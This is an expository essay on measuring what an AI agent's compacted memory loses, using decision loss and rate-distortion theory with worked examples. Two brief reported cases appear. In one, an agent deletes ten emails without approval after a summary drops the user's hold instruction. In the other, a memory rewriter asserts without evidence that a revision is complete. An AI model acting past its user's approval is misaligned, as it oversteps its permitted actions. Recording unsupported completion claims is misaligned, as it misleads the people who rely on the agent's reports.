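# Value of information as the measure of loss in agent memory

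## What does a summary of an agent's history lose?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, reading files, calling tools and exchanging messages with a user. The agent's history is everything it has observed, said and done so far. In long tasks, the history becomes too long or too expensive to reread at every step, so many agents replace the older part with something smaller, usually a written summary. This smaller replacement is the agent's memory.

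In *Fidelity Before Structure*, An (2026) placed the instruction "use type hints everywhere" in the third turn of a fifty-turn programming conversation. Type hints are notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable or function expects. A language model summarised the conversation at turn 40, and An afterwards asked about the user's coding style. The answer from the summary was "The user prefers a consistent code style with type hints." It still mentioned type hints, but it left out "everywhere" and presented the instruction as a preference.

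That loss is tiny in words and may be about one bit, the unit of information theory. But it could affect every file the agent writes from then on, if the agent takes a preference as permission to skip type hints in test code and small scripts. It could also have no effect on the work, if the agent puts type hints in everything anyway.

### Why agents summarise

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. The page compares this window to working memory. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for each of its latest models, enough to hold several long novels. An agent that works for hours can still fill it, since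 a single tool call may return thousands of tokens.

A long history becomes expensive well before it fills the context window. The model keeps nothing between steps, so the surrounding software has to resend the whole history each time, and every step is charged for all of it. An agent that takes 100 more steps with a history of 200,000 tokens rereads 20 million tokens, which costs $160 at the $8 per million that Anthropic lists for Claude Fable 5.2. With a summary of 10,000 tokens, the rereading costs $8. Caching, where the server reuses work it has already done on an unchanged opening stretch of text, narrows the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page for a competing model, lists cached input at a tenth of the normal rate, though both rates double for prompts above 272,000 tokens. Part of the expense comes from the hardware. Gou (2026) explains in *From Long Context to Selective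 Memory* that a longer input takes more computation to read, and that the intermediate results kept for each token occupy scarce processor memory while the model writes.

Models also use some parts of a long input less well than others. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports tests of three recent models whose accuracy fell as the input grew and was lowest when the relevant sentence was near the middle. *LEAPS* (2026) covers 30 models on inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and finds that longer inputs made them worse at tracking a changing state and at learning a pattern from examples.

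Researchers disagree about whether length by itself lowers accuracy. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that four of five models stayed at least 97% accurate when the added text was neutral filler, while a single statement that gave the queried item a rival value multiplied the loss by 9 to 110. Most of the filler tests stopped at 4,000 tokens, so they are weak evidence about an agent with a history of half a million tokens. But an agent's history is full of rival values, such as old versions of a file, plans the user has since dropped, and test results that no longer hold. There is a reason to remove text from the history whether the loss comes from length or from rival values.

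### Summaries, stores and retrieval

The most direct way to shrink a history is to keep a running summary. Developers call this compaction. When the context gets long, a model replaces the older turns with a summary of them. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service that does this and can keep the most recent turns word for word. Developers can also supply their own summarising prompt if the default drops something that a later turn needs. OpenAI's version of compaction returns an encrypted item that people are not meant to read, so a user cannot check whether it still contains "everywhere".

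An external store instead keeps text outside the context window, in files or a database, where it uses few tokens until the agent needs it. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a model creates and edits files in a directory that persists between sessions, and reopens them as needed. Anthropic suggests pairing the tool with compaction, so that the files hold any information that must not be lost in the summary.

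Retrieval brings stored text back into the context. Sometimes the agent opens a file, and in other systems software searches the store for passages that resemble the question. One of An's test systems split conversations into 512-character pieces, scored them by similarity of meaning and by shared keywords, and gave the model the 15 highest-scoring pieces. A store can hold the complete history and still fail, because the search may miss the passage that matters. A running summary loses information earlier, when the model writing it leaves something out.

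A summary removes 90 to 99% of a history's tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and two runs on the same history may keep different things. The percentage removed is a poor measure of harm. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that models with million-token windows scored about as well on long tasks when the experimenters forced compaction at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. But on recordings of real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than specifications of what to build. The type-hints instruction is of the kind dropped more often.

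A case in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) shows how much losing one sentence can change an agent's behavior. A user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent complied. Compaction then dropped that condition and changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

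Four terms help describe what went wrong in such cases. The writer is the process that turns the history into the memory, and the reader is the process that later uses the memory to act. The same model often does both jobs, hours apart, but when it reads, it has only what it wrote down earlier. The budget is the limit on the memory's size, in bits, tokens or number of distinct states. A query is a later question or task for which the reader uses the memory, such as "What are the user's coding preferences?" or "write the next module".

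### Measuring information in bits

Information theory measures how much a memory reveals about a history, regardless of how that information will be used. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about something before one learns it. If $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$ bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, while a toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict.

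Mutual information is the amount by which knowing a second variable reduces that uncertainty. If $X$ is the history and $M$ is the memory, then $I(X;M) = H(X) - H(X \mid M)$, where $H(X \mid M)$ is the uncertainty about the history that remains after reading the memory. Suppose the history is the ordered results of two fair coin tosses, so its entropy is two bits, and the memory records only the number of heads. If that number is zero or two, the reader can reconstruct both tosses. If it is one, which happens half the time, the reader cannot tell which toss came up heads and is missing one bit. On average, the reader is missing half a bit, so the memory carries 1.5 bits about the history.

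The one bit for "everywhere" comes from the same arithmetic, and is correct if the reader of the summary considers "everywhere" and one narrower rule equally likely. A reader who already assumed "everywhere" has lost less.

To get from bits to a judgement of the memory, one needs a distortion measure: a rule $d(X,M)$ that says how bad it is to hold a given memory in place of a given history. The rate is the number of bits the memory carries about the history, $I(X;M)$. Rate and distortion pull against each other, and rate-distortion theory, which Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, survey for decision-making agents, describes the best possible trade between them:

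$$D(R) = \min_{M:\; I(X;M)\le R} \mathbb{E}[d(X,M)]$$

The best memory is the one with the lowest average distortion among all memories that carry at most $R$ bits about the history. Increasing $R$ never raises this minimum distortion. We can also fix a tolerable distortion and find the fewest bits that achieve it.

The theory works with almost any distortion measure $d$ but does not supply one. In the two-toss example, suppose the writer can record only one bit. If $d$ counts the tosses the reader gets wrong, a note of the first toss leaves half an error on average, because the reader has to guess the second. A note of only whether the tosses matched leaves one error on average. If $d$ is instead 1 when the reader is wrong about whether the tosses matched and 0 otherwise, the note about matching is perfect and the note of the first toss is no better than a guess. Both notes carry exactly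 one bit, so their ranking depends entirely on the choice of $d$.

### What a piece of information is worth

In decision theory, one way to choose an action is to pick the one with the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how good it is, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Losses are utilities with the sign reversed, and they make the sums easier here.

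Someone leaving the house can take an umbrella or go without. The chance of rain is 30%. Carrying the umbrella is a nuisance, with a loss of 2 in any weather. Going without it has a loss of 10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. With no forecast, the expected loss is 2 with the umbrella and 0.3 × 10 = 3 without it. The best achievable loss, meaning the lowest expected loss of any choice given the available information, is therefore 2.

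With a perfect forecast, the person takes the umbrella only when it is going to rain. Taking it incurs a loss of 2 and leaving it at home on a dry day incurs none, so the lowest achievable expected loss drops from 2 to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The value of information is the gain in expected utility from deciding with a piece of information rather than without it, which here is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. If an agent facing this decision saw the forecast in the morning but by noon has only a summary that omits it, the agent has lost 1.4 in expected utility.

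The forecast also removes about 0.88 bits of uncertainty, regardless of the stakes. If the loss from getting wet were 1.5 instead of 10, the umbrella would not be worth carrying even if rain were certain. The person would leave it at home whatever the forecast, so the same 0.88 bits would be worth nothing.

### Three ways to score the loss

Agent memory has no settled measure of this kind. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (Ai, 2026) lists a theory of memory utility among the field's open problems. The three main candidates give different results for the type-hints summary.

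One measure of loss is how far the summary departs from the original words. An scored answers to the planted questions partly by exact match. The summary fails by that standard, but so would some harmless paraphrases. Taken to its limit, this measure favours storing the history word for word, whether or not the reader can get through all of it.

Another measure is decision loss, which is the expected loss of the best decisions made from the memory minus that of the best decisions made from the full history. It equals the value of the forgotten information, which is 1.4 in the umbrella case. By this measure, the loss from dropping the word "everywhere" is the harm that the missing type hints do in later work. That may be nothing if the project ends tomorrow, or a lot if ten people maintain the code for years. The drawback is that someone has to assign probabilities to that later work before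 it arrives.

The last candidate, usefulness for any future use, is meant to avoid those probabilities. Under it, a memory must serve every query in some wide class. For example, a summary would have to help the agent write the next module and also, months later, tell a new team member whether type hints were ever a firm rule.

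## Why measure the loss in decisions rather than in words?

The case for decision loss rests on four premises. An agent's memory matters only through its effect on what the agent later does. The agent has a utility function and a task distribution, meaning the probabilities it gives to the queries it may face. It maximises expected utility. Its memory budget is too small to hold everything, so some different histories must produce the same memory.

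Suppose an agent must choose between two memories that both fit its budget. If memory matters only through later action, the agent prefers the memory from which its best decisions have the higher expected utility. The task distribution gives the probability of each query, and the utility function gives the value of each outcome. A score based on words kept or bits carried may rank the two memories the same way, but when it doesn't, it puts first the memory that the agent expects to do worse with. The agent needs a ranking because its budget is limited. With unlimited room, it could keep its whole history.

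### What the agent would pay to get its history back

Let $H$ be the history, $M$ the memory, $Q$ the query and $Y$ the facts about the world that determine how an action turns out. The loss from taking action $a$ is $\ell(Y,Q,a)$. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, define the lowest expected loss that any reader could achieve from a memory as

$$R^*(M)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,Q,\pi(M,Q))\big]$$

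Here $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action from the memory and the query, and the average runs over histories, queries and states of the world. Putting the full history in place of the memory gives $R^*(H)$. In these terms, decision loss is

$$D(M)=R^*(M)-R^*(H)$$

The subtraction matters because forgetting doesn't cause every loss. If a project's tests are unreliable, an agent that remembers everything will still sometimes ship broken code.

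Decision loss cannot be negative, because the history is always at least as good as a summary of it. An agent that has the history could write the summary and then do whatever the summary's reader would have done. Lin and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be able to do this within its resources. A language model that loses track of things in a very long input may not meet that condition, and then it can do better in practice with a good summary than with the full history. $R^*$ is defined for the best possible reader, so it excludes such failings.

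Suppose the agent can restore its history before the query arrives by giving up $c$ units of utility. Its expected loss is $R^*(H)+c$ if it does and $R^*(M)$ if it doesn't. It should restore the history whenever $c$ is less than $D(M)$, so decision loss is the most utility the agent should give up to get its history back. This limit may not hold for money, since a dollar may matter more to the agent after a bad outcome than after a good one.

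Comparing the memory with no memory at all splits the value of the history into two parts. Write $R^*(\varnothing)$ for the lowest expected loss with nothing to go on. The history's original value is $V^*(H)=R^*(\varnothing)-R^*(H)$, and the memory's retained value is $V^*(M)=R^*(\varnothing)-R^*(M)$. It follows that

$$V^*(H)=V^*(M)+D(M)$$

The history's value divides into what the memory retains and what it loses. Lin and colleagues also define a realised value for a particular reader, which is its expected loss with no memory minus its expected loss with $M$. Realised value can be negative, because an actual reader may misuse what it remembers.

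### Three linked projects

Lin and colleagues give a small example whose values can be calculated exactly. An agent looks after three projects called Quince, Rue and Verbena. There is a 1/2 chance that Quince's implementation is complete and, independently, a 1/2 chance that Rue has a valid audit receipt. Verbena can go out as a joint release only if Quince is complete and Rue's receipt is valid. When work resumes, the agent commits to a plan that covers whether Quince is complete, whether Rue's receipt is valid and whether to release Verbena. Mistakes about Quince and Rue each have a loss of 1/4, and a wrong decision about Verbena has a loss of 1/2.

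With its full history, the agent knows both facts and loses nothing. If it has no history, it has an even chance of being wrong about Quince and about Rue, and each adds 1/8 to the loss. Its best choice for Verbena is to hold the release, which is wrong only when both conditions are met. That happens with probability 1/4 and adds another 1/8. The total loss is 3/8, which is therefore the history's original value.

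Suppose the writer records Quince's status and drops the receipt. The reader gets Quince right but still has to guess about Rue, which adds 1/8 to the expected loss. If Quince is incomplete, the reader knows to hold Verbena. If Quince is complete, which happens half the time, the right decision about Verbena depends on the missing receipt, and the reader is wrong half the time. That adds another 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The expected loss is therefore 1/4, and the memory retains 3/8 − 1/4 = 1/8. The decision loss, which Lin and colleagues call the writing deficit, is 1/4.

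Recovering the receipt is therefore worth 1/4 to the agent on average. Depending on what the note contains, it is worth 1/8 if Quince is incomplete and 3/8 if Quince is complete, because in that case the receipt also settles the release.

The writer could have done better with a note of the same size that records only whether Verbena can go out. If it can, the reader knows that Quince is complete and Rue's receipt is valid. If it can't, three equally likely histories remain. The best guess is then "no" for both Quince and Rue, and each guess is wrong a third of the time. The expected loss is 3/4 × (1/12 + 1/12) = 1/8.

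| Memory | Bits about the history | Lowest expected loss | Retained value | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Quince's status | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Whether Verbena can go out | 0.81 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Both facts | 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 0 |

The note about Verbena carries fewer bits of information than the note about Quince but is worth twice as much, so a writer who maximised bits would have mistakenly kept the note about Quince.

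Lin and colleagues also consider a clumsier reader that defaults to "no" for all three projects whenever it lacks either fact. With the note about Quince, this reader still has an expected loss of 3/8, so the note's realised value is zero, although its retained value is 1/8.

### Turning decision loss into a distortion measure

Rate-distortion theory requires a more specific measure than $D(M)$, one that scores a single history against a single memory state. But a memory state has no meaning by itself. If the memory is one bit, a 1 could mean "Quince is complete" or "hold the release", depending on the convention between writer and reader.

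The solution is to describe each memory state by what the reader would do with it. The reader will respond to each possible query with some action, so a memory state amounts to a plan that gives an action for every query. Write $a$ for the plan and $a(q)$ for the action it gives when the query is $q$. The distortion between a history $h$ and a plan $a$ is the extra loss the agent should expect from following that plan instead of the best one for that history:

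$$d(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,Q,a(Q))\mid H=h\big]-\min_{a'}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,Q,a'(Q))\mid H=h\big]$$

This is never negative, and is zero when no plan would have been better. If the reader uses its best plan for each memory state, the average of $d$ over all histories is $D(M)$.

In the three-project case, the note "Quince is complete" can stand for the plan "Quince is done, the audit stands, release Verbena". Its distortion is 0 if the receipt is valid and 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 if it is not. The note "Quince is incomplete" stands for "no" to all three. Its distortion is 0 if the receipt is invalid and 1/4 if it is valid. The four histories are equally likely, so the average is 1/4, as before.

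$d(h,a)$ does not depend on the actual query or the actual state of the world, because the expectation averages over both. Information theorists use the same step in "indirect" rate-distortion problems, where the writer sees only a noisy version of what the reader cares about. A typical example is speech recorded in a noisy room, when the listener wants only the speech. Kostina and Verdú (2014), in *Nonasymptotic noisy lossy source coding*, trace the idea to Dobrushin and Tsybakov, who showed that such a problem is equivalent, over long sequences, to ordinary compression with a modified distortion measure. Witsenhausen later explored how many indirect problems can be handled this way.

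Kipnis, Rini and Goldsmith (2015) set out the short proof in *Indirect Rate-Distortion Function of a Binary i.i.d Source*. It averages the original distortion over everything the hidden source might have been, given what the writer saw. This leaves the expected distortion unchanged because the compressed version depends on the hidden source only through what the writer saw. For an agent, the hidden source is the state of the world together with the coming query, and the writer sees the history. The writer must have no other clue to the query. Anything else the reader can see when it acts, such as the current files, counts as part of the query. *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) explains that the equality holds for a single use as well as for long sequences. An agent with only one history needs the single-use version.

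Kipnis and colleagues analyze a string of binary digits, some of which noise has flipped. Suppose an agent's log of passed and failed tests is wrong 10% of the time, and passes and failures are equally common. A memory that reproduces the log perfectly will still mislead the reader about 10% of the tests, and extra bits cannot help. Because $d(h,a)$ subtracts the best achievable loss, it excludes this unavoidable error. Kipnis and colleagues also show that extra bits reduce errors more slowly as the noise increases, which is a reason to spend less of the budget on unreliable parts of the history.

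The argument so far concerns average loss, but some designers care more about the chance that total loss over a long run exceeds a limit. Kostina and Verdú show that the modified measure is not fully equivalent to the original for that purpose when the run is finite, because averaging discards the variation that the hidden source adds.

### When the task is to quote

Word-for-word fidelity is a special case of this measure. Suppose the only query is "repeat the history exactly", with a loss of 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for any error. A plan is then a text to recite, and $d(h,a)$ equals this loss, which is exact-match scoring. If the query instead asks for the word at a randomly chosen position, the distortion is the share of words that the reader gets wrong.

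Scoring a summary by its words assumes a task distribution in which the agent only ever has to quote and every word matters equally. That is sometimes close to the truth. A file path with one wrong character is useless, and a lawyer's agent may have to produce the exact wording of a clause, so minimising decision loss in those cases means keeping the exact words. But An's type-hints instruction can be reworded, since "annotate every function and variable, no exceptions" should lead to the same code despite having almost no words in common with the original.

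### How much a given number of bits can be worth

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) gave the value of information its standard form in decision analysis. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost or the lowest rival bid. The cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The company's best bid earns an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost first would add 1/96, and learning the rival bid would add 27/96. Learning both would add 29/96, which is more than the two separate gains combined.

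The three projects show the same effect more strongly. Quince's status alone is worth 1/8, and so is Rue's, but together they are worth 3/8. A writer that measured each fact's value separately and kept the most valuable ones could therefore choose badly.

Howard's method puts a price on a particular piece of information. A writer with a limited budget has a further problem, which is to find the most valuable information that fits. Ruslan Stratonovich worked on this in the Soviet Union in the mid-1960s. Belavkin (2014), in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*, gives his central quantity as the highest expected utility achievable with at most $R$ bits of mutual information. With $u(H,A)$ as the utility of plan $A$ when the history is $H$, it is

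$$\bar u(R)=\max_{p(a\mid h):\; I(H;A)\le R}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(H,A)\big]$$

The value of $R$ bits is the improvement over having none, $\bar u(R)-\bar u(0)$. Kamatsuka, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *An Algorithm for Computing the Stratonovich's Value of Information*, write it as avoided loss and note that it corresponds to the distortion-rate function. If the distortion is the extra loss $d(h,a)$, the value of $R$ bits is exactly $D(0)-D(R)$. When the writer uses all the bits as well as possible, this value rises with $R$ and flattens out, so later bits are worth less than earlier ones.

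The formula limits the information in the plan, though the budget applies to the memory. A theorem that Kamatsuka and colleagues generalise from Stratonovich justifies limiting the plan instead. The reader works out its plan from the memory, so the plan cannot carry more information about the history than the memory does. No memory with $R$ bits can therefore be worth more than the formula allows, and a memory that records the recommended plan reaches that limit. On a tight budget, the ideal memory is a set of instructions for what to do next and need not describe what happened. But a plan has to cover every query the agent may face, and if the queries are varied enough, the plan may need as many bits as a description would.

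The trade-off also applies when an agent decides what to learn. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) considers agents that cannot learn everything about their environment, such as a program that has to learn Go on a phone. The agent chooses a simpler target than the best possible strategy. The rate is the number of bits about the environment that it needs to identify the target, and the distortion is the reward it gives up by choosing that target. The designer sets the relative weight of the two with one number, and the agent computes its own target and revises it as it learns. A writer makes the same trade-off with bits about the history, except that it discards bits it already has, while the learner never collects them.

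*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (Min and Russo, 2023) shows how much memory an agent can save by keeping only what affects its decisions. It simulates a repeated choice between two options over 1,000 periods. The payoffs of both options swung up and down together, but the gap between them moved slowly, and the better option changed only five times. Recording which option was better at the start and when each change happened takes about 44 bits. A full record of the payoffs would contain 2,000 numbers, and most of their variation doesn't affect the choice. The learning algorithms tested were sensitive to how fast the gap moved, but not to the swings that both options shared.

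### What a bit means for one agent with one memory

Shannon's rate-distortion theorem concerns long sequences of similar items compressed together. An agent has one history and writes one memory, so it is less obvious what a limit on mutual information means for the agent.

In the umbrella decision, the perfect forecast carried 0.88 bits and was worth 1.4. Suppose a note reads "take it" or "leave it" but is wrong on 2% of rainy days and 24% of dry days. It carries about 0.40 bits about the forecast and is worth about 1.0, the most that 0.40 bits can be worth here. But the note still takes up a whole binary digit, which the writer could have used to record the forecast correctly and keep the full 1.4. The writer can save the other 0.6 bits only by encoding many days together.

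Stratonovich distinguished three measures of a memory's size: the mutual information between memory and history, the entropy of the memory, and the logarithm of the number of states it can take. As Belavkin explains, the mutual information is never larger than the entropy, and the entropy is never larger than the logarithm of the number of states. A limit on mutual information is therefore the most permissive of the three. A context window limits the number of states, since only so many different texts fit into it. For a single agent, then, $D(R)$ is a lower bound on the decision loss of any memory with $2^R$ states, and even the best such memory may have a larger loss.

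Recent results show that the gap need not be large. *Single-shot lossy compression* (Kostina, 2026) considers a writer that must always keep the distortion of a single item below a fixed limit. If this requires at least $R$ bits of mutual information, the memory's entropy need not exceed $R+\log_2(R+1)+1.44$ bits. When $R$ is 1,000, the excess is at most about 11 bits. When $R$ is 1, the excess can be as much as 2.4 bits, so for very small memories it is safer to count states, as in the three-project table.

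Decision loss is an average, and *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (2017) covers average losses, provided the writer and reader share a source of random numbers. *Discrete Layered Entropy, Conditional Compression and a Tighter Strong Functional Representation Lemma* (Li, 2025) reduces the excess in the underlying lemma to $\log_2(R+3.4)+1$ bits, which is again about 11 bits for a memory of 1,000 bits. These guarantees allow some histories to have longer memories than others. An agent with a fixed token limit cannot exceed it for one history by using less for another, so the guarantees are only approximate for that agent.

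### Whose utility counts?

The agent in *Lost in Context Compaction* that deleted ten emails without approval was following the instructions in its summary. The memory was fine when judged by the goal stated in that summary. The loss function therefore has to come from the person the agent works for, as stated before the compression. Otherwise, the writer of the memory could make any memory look good by changing the goal along with the facts.

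Sometimes several people depend on one agent. In the three-project example, let the loss from a mistake be $w_Q$ for Quince and $w_R$ for Rue. Lin and colleagues show that the expected loss from keeping only Quince's status is higher than from keeping only Rue's by $(w_R-w_Q)/2$. With equal weights, the two notes are equally good. If Quince and Rue have different owners, each owner will want weights that favour their own project, and the theory provides no basis for choosing between those weights.

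Mahr and Csibra argue in *Why Do We Remember?* (2018) that human memory for particular events has a largely communicative function, because people need to be able to justify their claims about the past to others, including claims about who promised what to whom. If they are right, accounting to other people is part of the purpose of memory rather than an artificial addition, and a good loss function should include it. An agent should then remember who gave an instruction as well as what it was. They do not say how much weight each person should get, so someone still has to decide that before a writer can compare memories.

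### What if the goals change?

Some changes in goals are predictable. Abin, Gohari and Eckford (2026), in *Subjective Distortion*, study agents whose needs depend on what they have just done, such as a viewer who has watched the first episode of a series and now wants the second. They measure distortion as an opportunity cost, the best possible reward minus the reward received, and let it depend on both the previous and the current action. The framework still applies, but the mathematics is harder, and they obtain upper and lower bounds on the rate instead of an exact formula.

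The task distribution can include a predictable change of goal, because the goal can be part of the query, but it can't include an unforeseen one. In the three-project case, the best small note records whether Verbena can go out. If the user cancels Verbena, drops Rue and asks only whether Quince is finished, a reader with that note will be wrong a quarter of the time. With the note about Quince, which was worth half as much under the old goals, the reader will always be right.

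De Brigard's *Is Memory for Remembering?* (2014) argues that human memory belongs to a larger system that uses pieces of past experience to imagine what might happen and what might have happened. This suggests that an agent could prepare for new goals by storing pieces of events, which are more adaptable than finished plans because a person can recombine them for a purpose that did not exist when the events took place. Stratonovich's result that the ideal memory instead records a plan assumes a fixed task distribution. An agent that may get new goals should spread its probabilities over many more queries, and a plan that covers all of them starts to look like a description of the events. Measuring loss in decisions can therefore account for uncertainty about goals if the agent's task distribution includes that uncertainty. It does not protect an agent that is confident and wrong about its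 future tasks.

### Is an accurate memory valuable apart from its use?

The most disputable premise is that memory matters only through later action. Lin and colleagues describe a case from a real project that seems to count against it. A model rewriting an agent's memory added, with no support in its input, that an earlier revision was complete. The revision was in fact complete, so the rewritten memory led to more accurate answers to later questions, but it seems wrong to call it a better memory.

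Decision loss can explain part of the unease. It averages over all the histories the writer might have faced, so it measures the writer's general practice rather than one lucky result. A writer that marks work as complete without evidence will sometimes do so when the work is unfinished, which raises its expected loss. A user may also ask later how the agent knows that the revision is complete. If the task distribution includes such queries, an unsupported claim is a worse memory even when it is true.

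De Brigard's account also supports the premise here, because it treats many ordinary memory errors as by-products of a system that is working properly. Avishai Margalit's *The Ethics of Memory* (2002) is the stronger challenge. Margalit discusses an army officer who could not recall the name of a soldier killed under his command, and the public anger that followed. No later decision depended on the name. People thought the officer owed it to the soldier to remember, and Margalit argues that close relationships do create such duties.

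A designer who agrees could add a penalty for forgetting certain things, whether or not anyone will ask about them. The mathematics would still work, but the designer would have to set the size of the penalty on ethical grounds, since no forecast of future tasks could determine it. For a coding agent, the penalty would probably be small, because most reasons to want an accurate record of its work, such as audits, disputes and explanations to the user, involve questions that someone may actually ask it.

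## Which differences between histories can be forgotten without loss?

If a memory matters only because it affects later decisions, an agent can forget the difference between two histories whenever the same action would be right after both. Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Remember the Decision, Not the Description*, formalize this for an agent limited to a fixed number of memory states, $K$. They prove when histories can share a state, bound the number of states an agent needs, and use the result to build a memory system called DeMem.

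In the model, an encoder uses the history and the current query to select one of the $K$ states. The reader then acts from that state and the query. Because the encoder sees the query, the results apply less directly to an agent that has to write its memory before it knows the query, but the basic rule is easier to state.

### One action for several histories

Fix a query $q$, and let $\mu_q(h,a)$ be the expected reward, between 0 and 1, of taking action $a$ when the history is $h$. The suboptimality gap is the reward the agent gives up by taking $a$ instead of the best action for that history:

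$$\Delta_q(h,a)=\max_{a'}\mu_q(h,a')-\mu_q(h,a)$$

This gap is the distortion $d(h,a)$ from the derivation of decision loss, restricted to one query and written with rewards instead of losses. Decision loss averages the gap over histories, whereas Zou and colleagues mostly judge a memory by its largest gap.

Under their "forgetting boundary", a set of histories can share one memory state with a loss of at most $\epsilon$ exactly when some single action has a gap of at most $\epsilon$ for every history in the set.

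If such an action exists, the reader can take it whenever it sees the shared state, and it never loses more than $\epsilon$. Conversely, a reader that sees the same state and query takes the same action whichever history came before. If that reader never loses more than $\epsilon$, the action has a gap of at most $\epsilon$ for every history in the set.

With $\epsilon=0$, histories can share a state without loss exactly when they have a best action in common, regardless of how similar they sound. Suppose an agent on a software project gets the query "Can the new version go out today?" It can release the version, hold it, or ask Ana, who manages the project. The table gives invented expected rewards for four histories, with the gaps in brackets.

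| History | Release | Hold | Ask Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$: "Ana has approved the login page." | 1.0 (0) | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.6 (0.4) |
| $h_2$: "Ana has not approved the login page." | 0.1 (0.9) | 0.6 (0.4) | 1.0 (0) |
| $h_3$: "The payment tests crash on Windows." | 0 (0.8) | 0.8 (0) | 0.3 (0.5) |
| $h_4$: "The company has frozen releases until Monday." | 0.1 (0.85) | 0.9 (0.05) | 0.95 (0) |

The first two histories differ by one word, but no action suits both. Asking Ana is the best compromise, and it still loses 0.4 after $h_1$. The last two share almost no words, yet holding the release loses nothing after $h_3$ and only 0.05 after $h_4$. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.05 can merge those two histories.

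The agent could instead merge $h_4$ with $h_2$ at no loss, because asking Ana is best after both (she might grant an exception to the freeze). But merging $h_2$ with $h_3$ would cause a loss of 0.4. Two histories can therefore each be compatible with a third but not with each other, so pairwise compatibility doesn't always determine a grouping, and the agent has to choose one.

Three histories may be unable to share a memory state even when any two of them can. Suppose the query is "Book the meeting for this week", and the only options are Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The user ruled out Monday in one history, Tuesday in another and Wednesday in a third. Any two of these histories can share a state because one day works for both, but no day works for all three. A reader that chose a day at random would limit its expected loss to 1/3 in each history, but Zou and colleagues assume a reader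 that always gives the same response to the same input.

### How many states does an agent need?

The covering number at $\epsilon$ is the smallest number of groups into which the agent can divide its histories so that each group has one action whose gap is at most $\epsilon$ for every history in the group. By the forgetting boundary, this is also the fewest memory states that can keep the worst-case loss within $\epsilon$. In the release example, three states are enough to avoid any loss, with $h_2$ and $h_4$ sharing one state and $h_1$ and $h_3$ each having their own. With two states the lowest worst-case loss is 0.4, and with one it is 0.5.

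The covering number is hard to calculate in larger problems, so a lower bound is useful. The packing number at $\epsilon$ is the size of the largest set of histories in which no two can share a state with a loss of at most $\epsilon$. If the memory has fewer states than this set has histories, two of the histories must share a state, and the loss exceeds $\epsilon$.

Zou and colleagues state this bound more weakly than they need to. Their theorem assumes that the histories are incompatible at $2\epsilon$ to show that the loss exceeds $\epsilon$, but their proof works without the factor of two. In the release example, putting any two of $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ in the same state causes a loss of at least 0.4. The theorem as stated guarantees only that a two-state memory loses at least 0.2, while the same argument without the extra factor gives the true figure of 0.4.

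The packing number also gives a minimum number of bits. If the three incompatible histories are equally likely, a memory that keeps the loss below 0.4 must let the reader tell them apart, so it must carry at least $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits about which one occurred.

But the packing number can be far lower than the number of states the agent needs. In the meeting example, no two histories conflict, so the packing number is 1, but the agent needs two states. The gap can grow without limit. For example, if there are 100 histories and each pair has an action that suits only those two, the packing number is still 1, but the agent needs 50 states.

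Worst-case loss also ignores how likely each history is. Zou and colleagues give an example with two histories, one of which has a small probability $\delta$. The two share an action that is perfect for the common history and useless for the rare one, so the worst-case loss is 1 and the average loss is $\delta$. An agent that minimises decision loss would merge the two histories if $\delta$ were small enough and the freed memory state were useful elsewhere. The worst-case and average standards agree only when the agent accepts no loss, provided every history has some chance of occurring.

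Even when all the rewards are known, finding the best grouping is NP-complete. A proposed grouping is easy to check, but no known method finds the best one quickly in every case. The proof uses set cover, the problem of choosing at most $K$ sets from a collection so that together they contain every element. Each element becomes a history, and each set becomes an action that earns 1 for the histories in the set and 0 for the rest. A group of histories then has a loss-free action exactly when one set contains the whole group, so a loss-free memory with $K$ states is equivalent to a cover with $K$ sets. A quick method for the memory problem would therefore also solve set cover quickly.

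### Keeping only the distinctions that affect reward

McCallum (1993), in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, describes a learning agent that has to remember what came before because it cannot fully perceive its situation. The agent starts with few internal states and splits one only when the split helps it predict utility. Wierstra and Wiering (2004) report in *Utile Distinction Hidden Markov Models* that this refuted Lonnie Chrisman's conjecture that an agent could not draw distinctions on the basis of utility. They add that the method was slow and looked back only one step when it considered a split.

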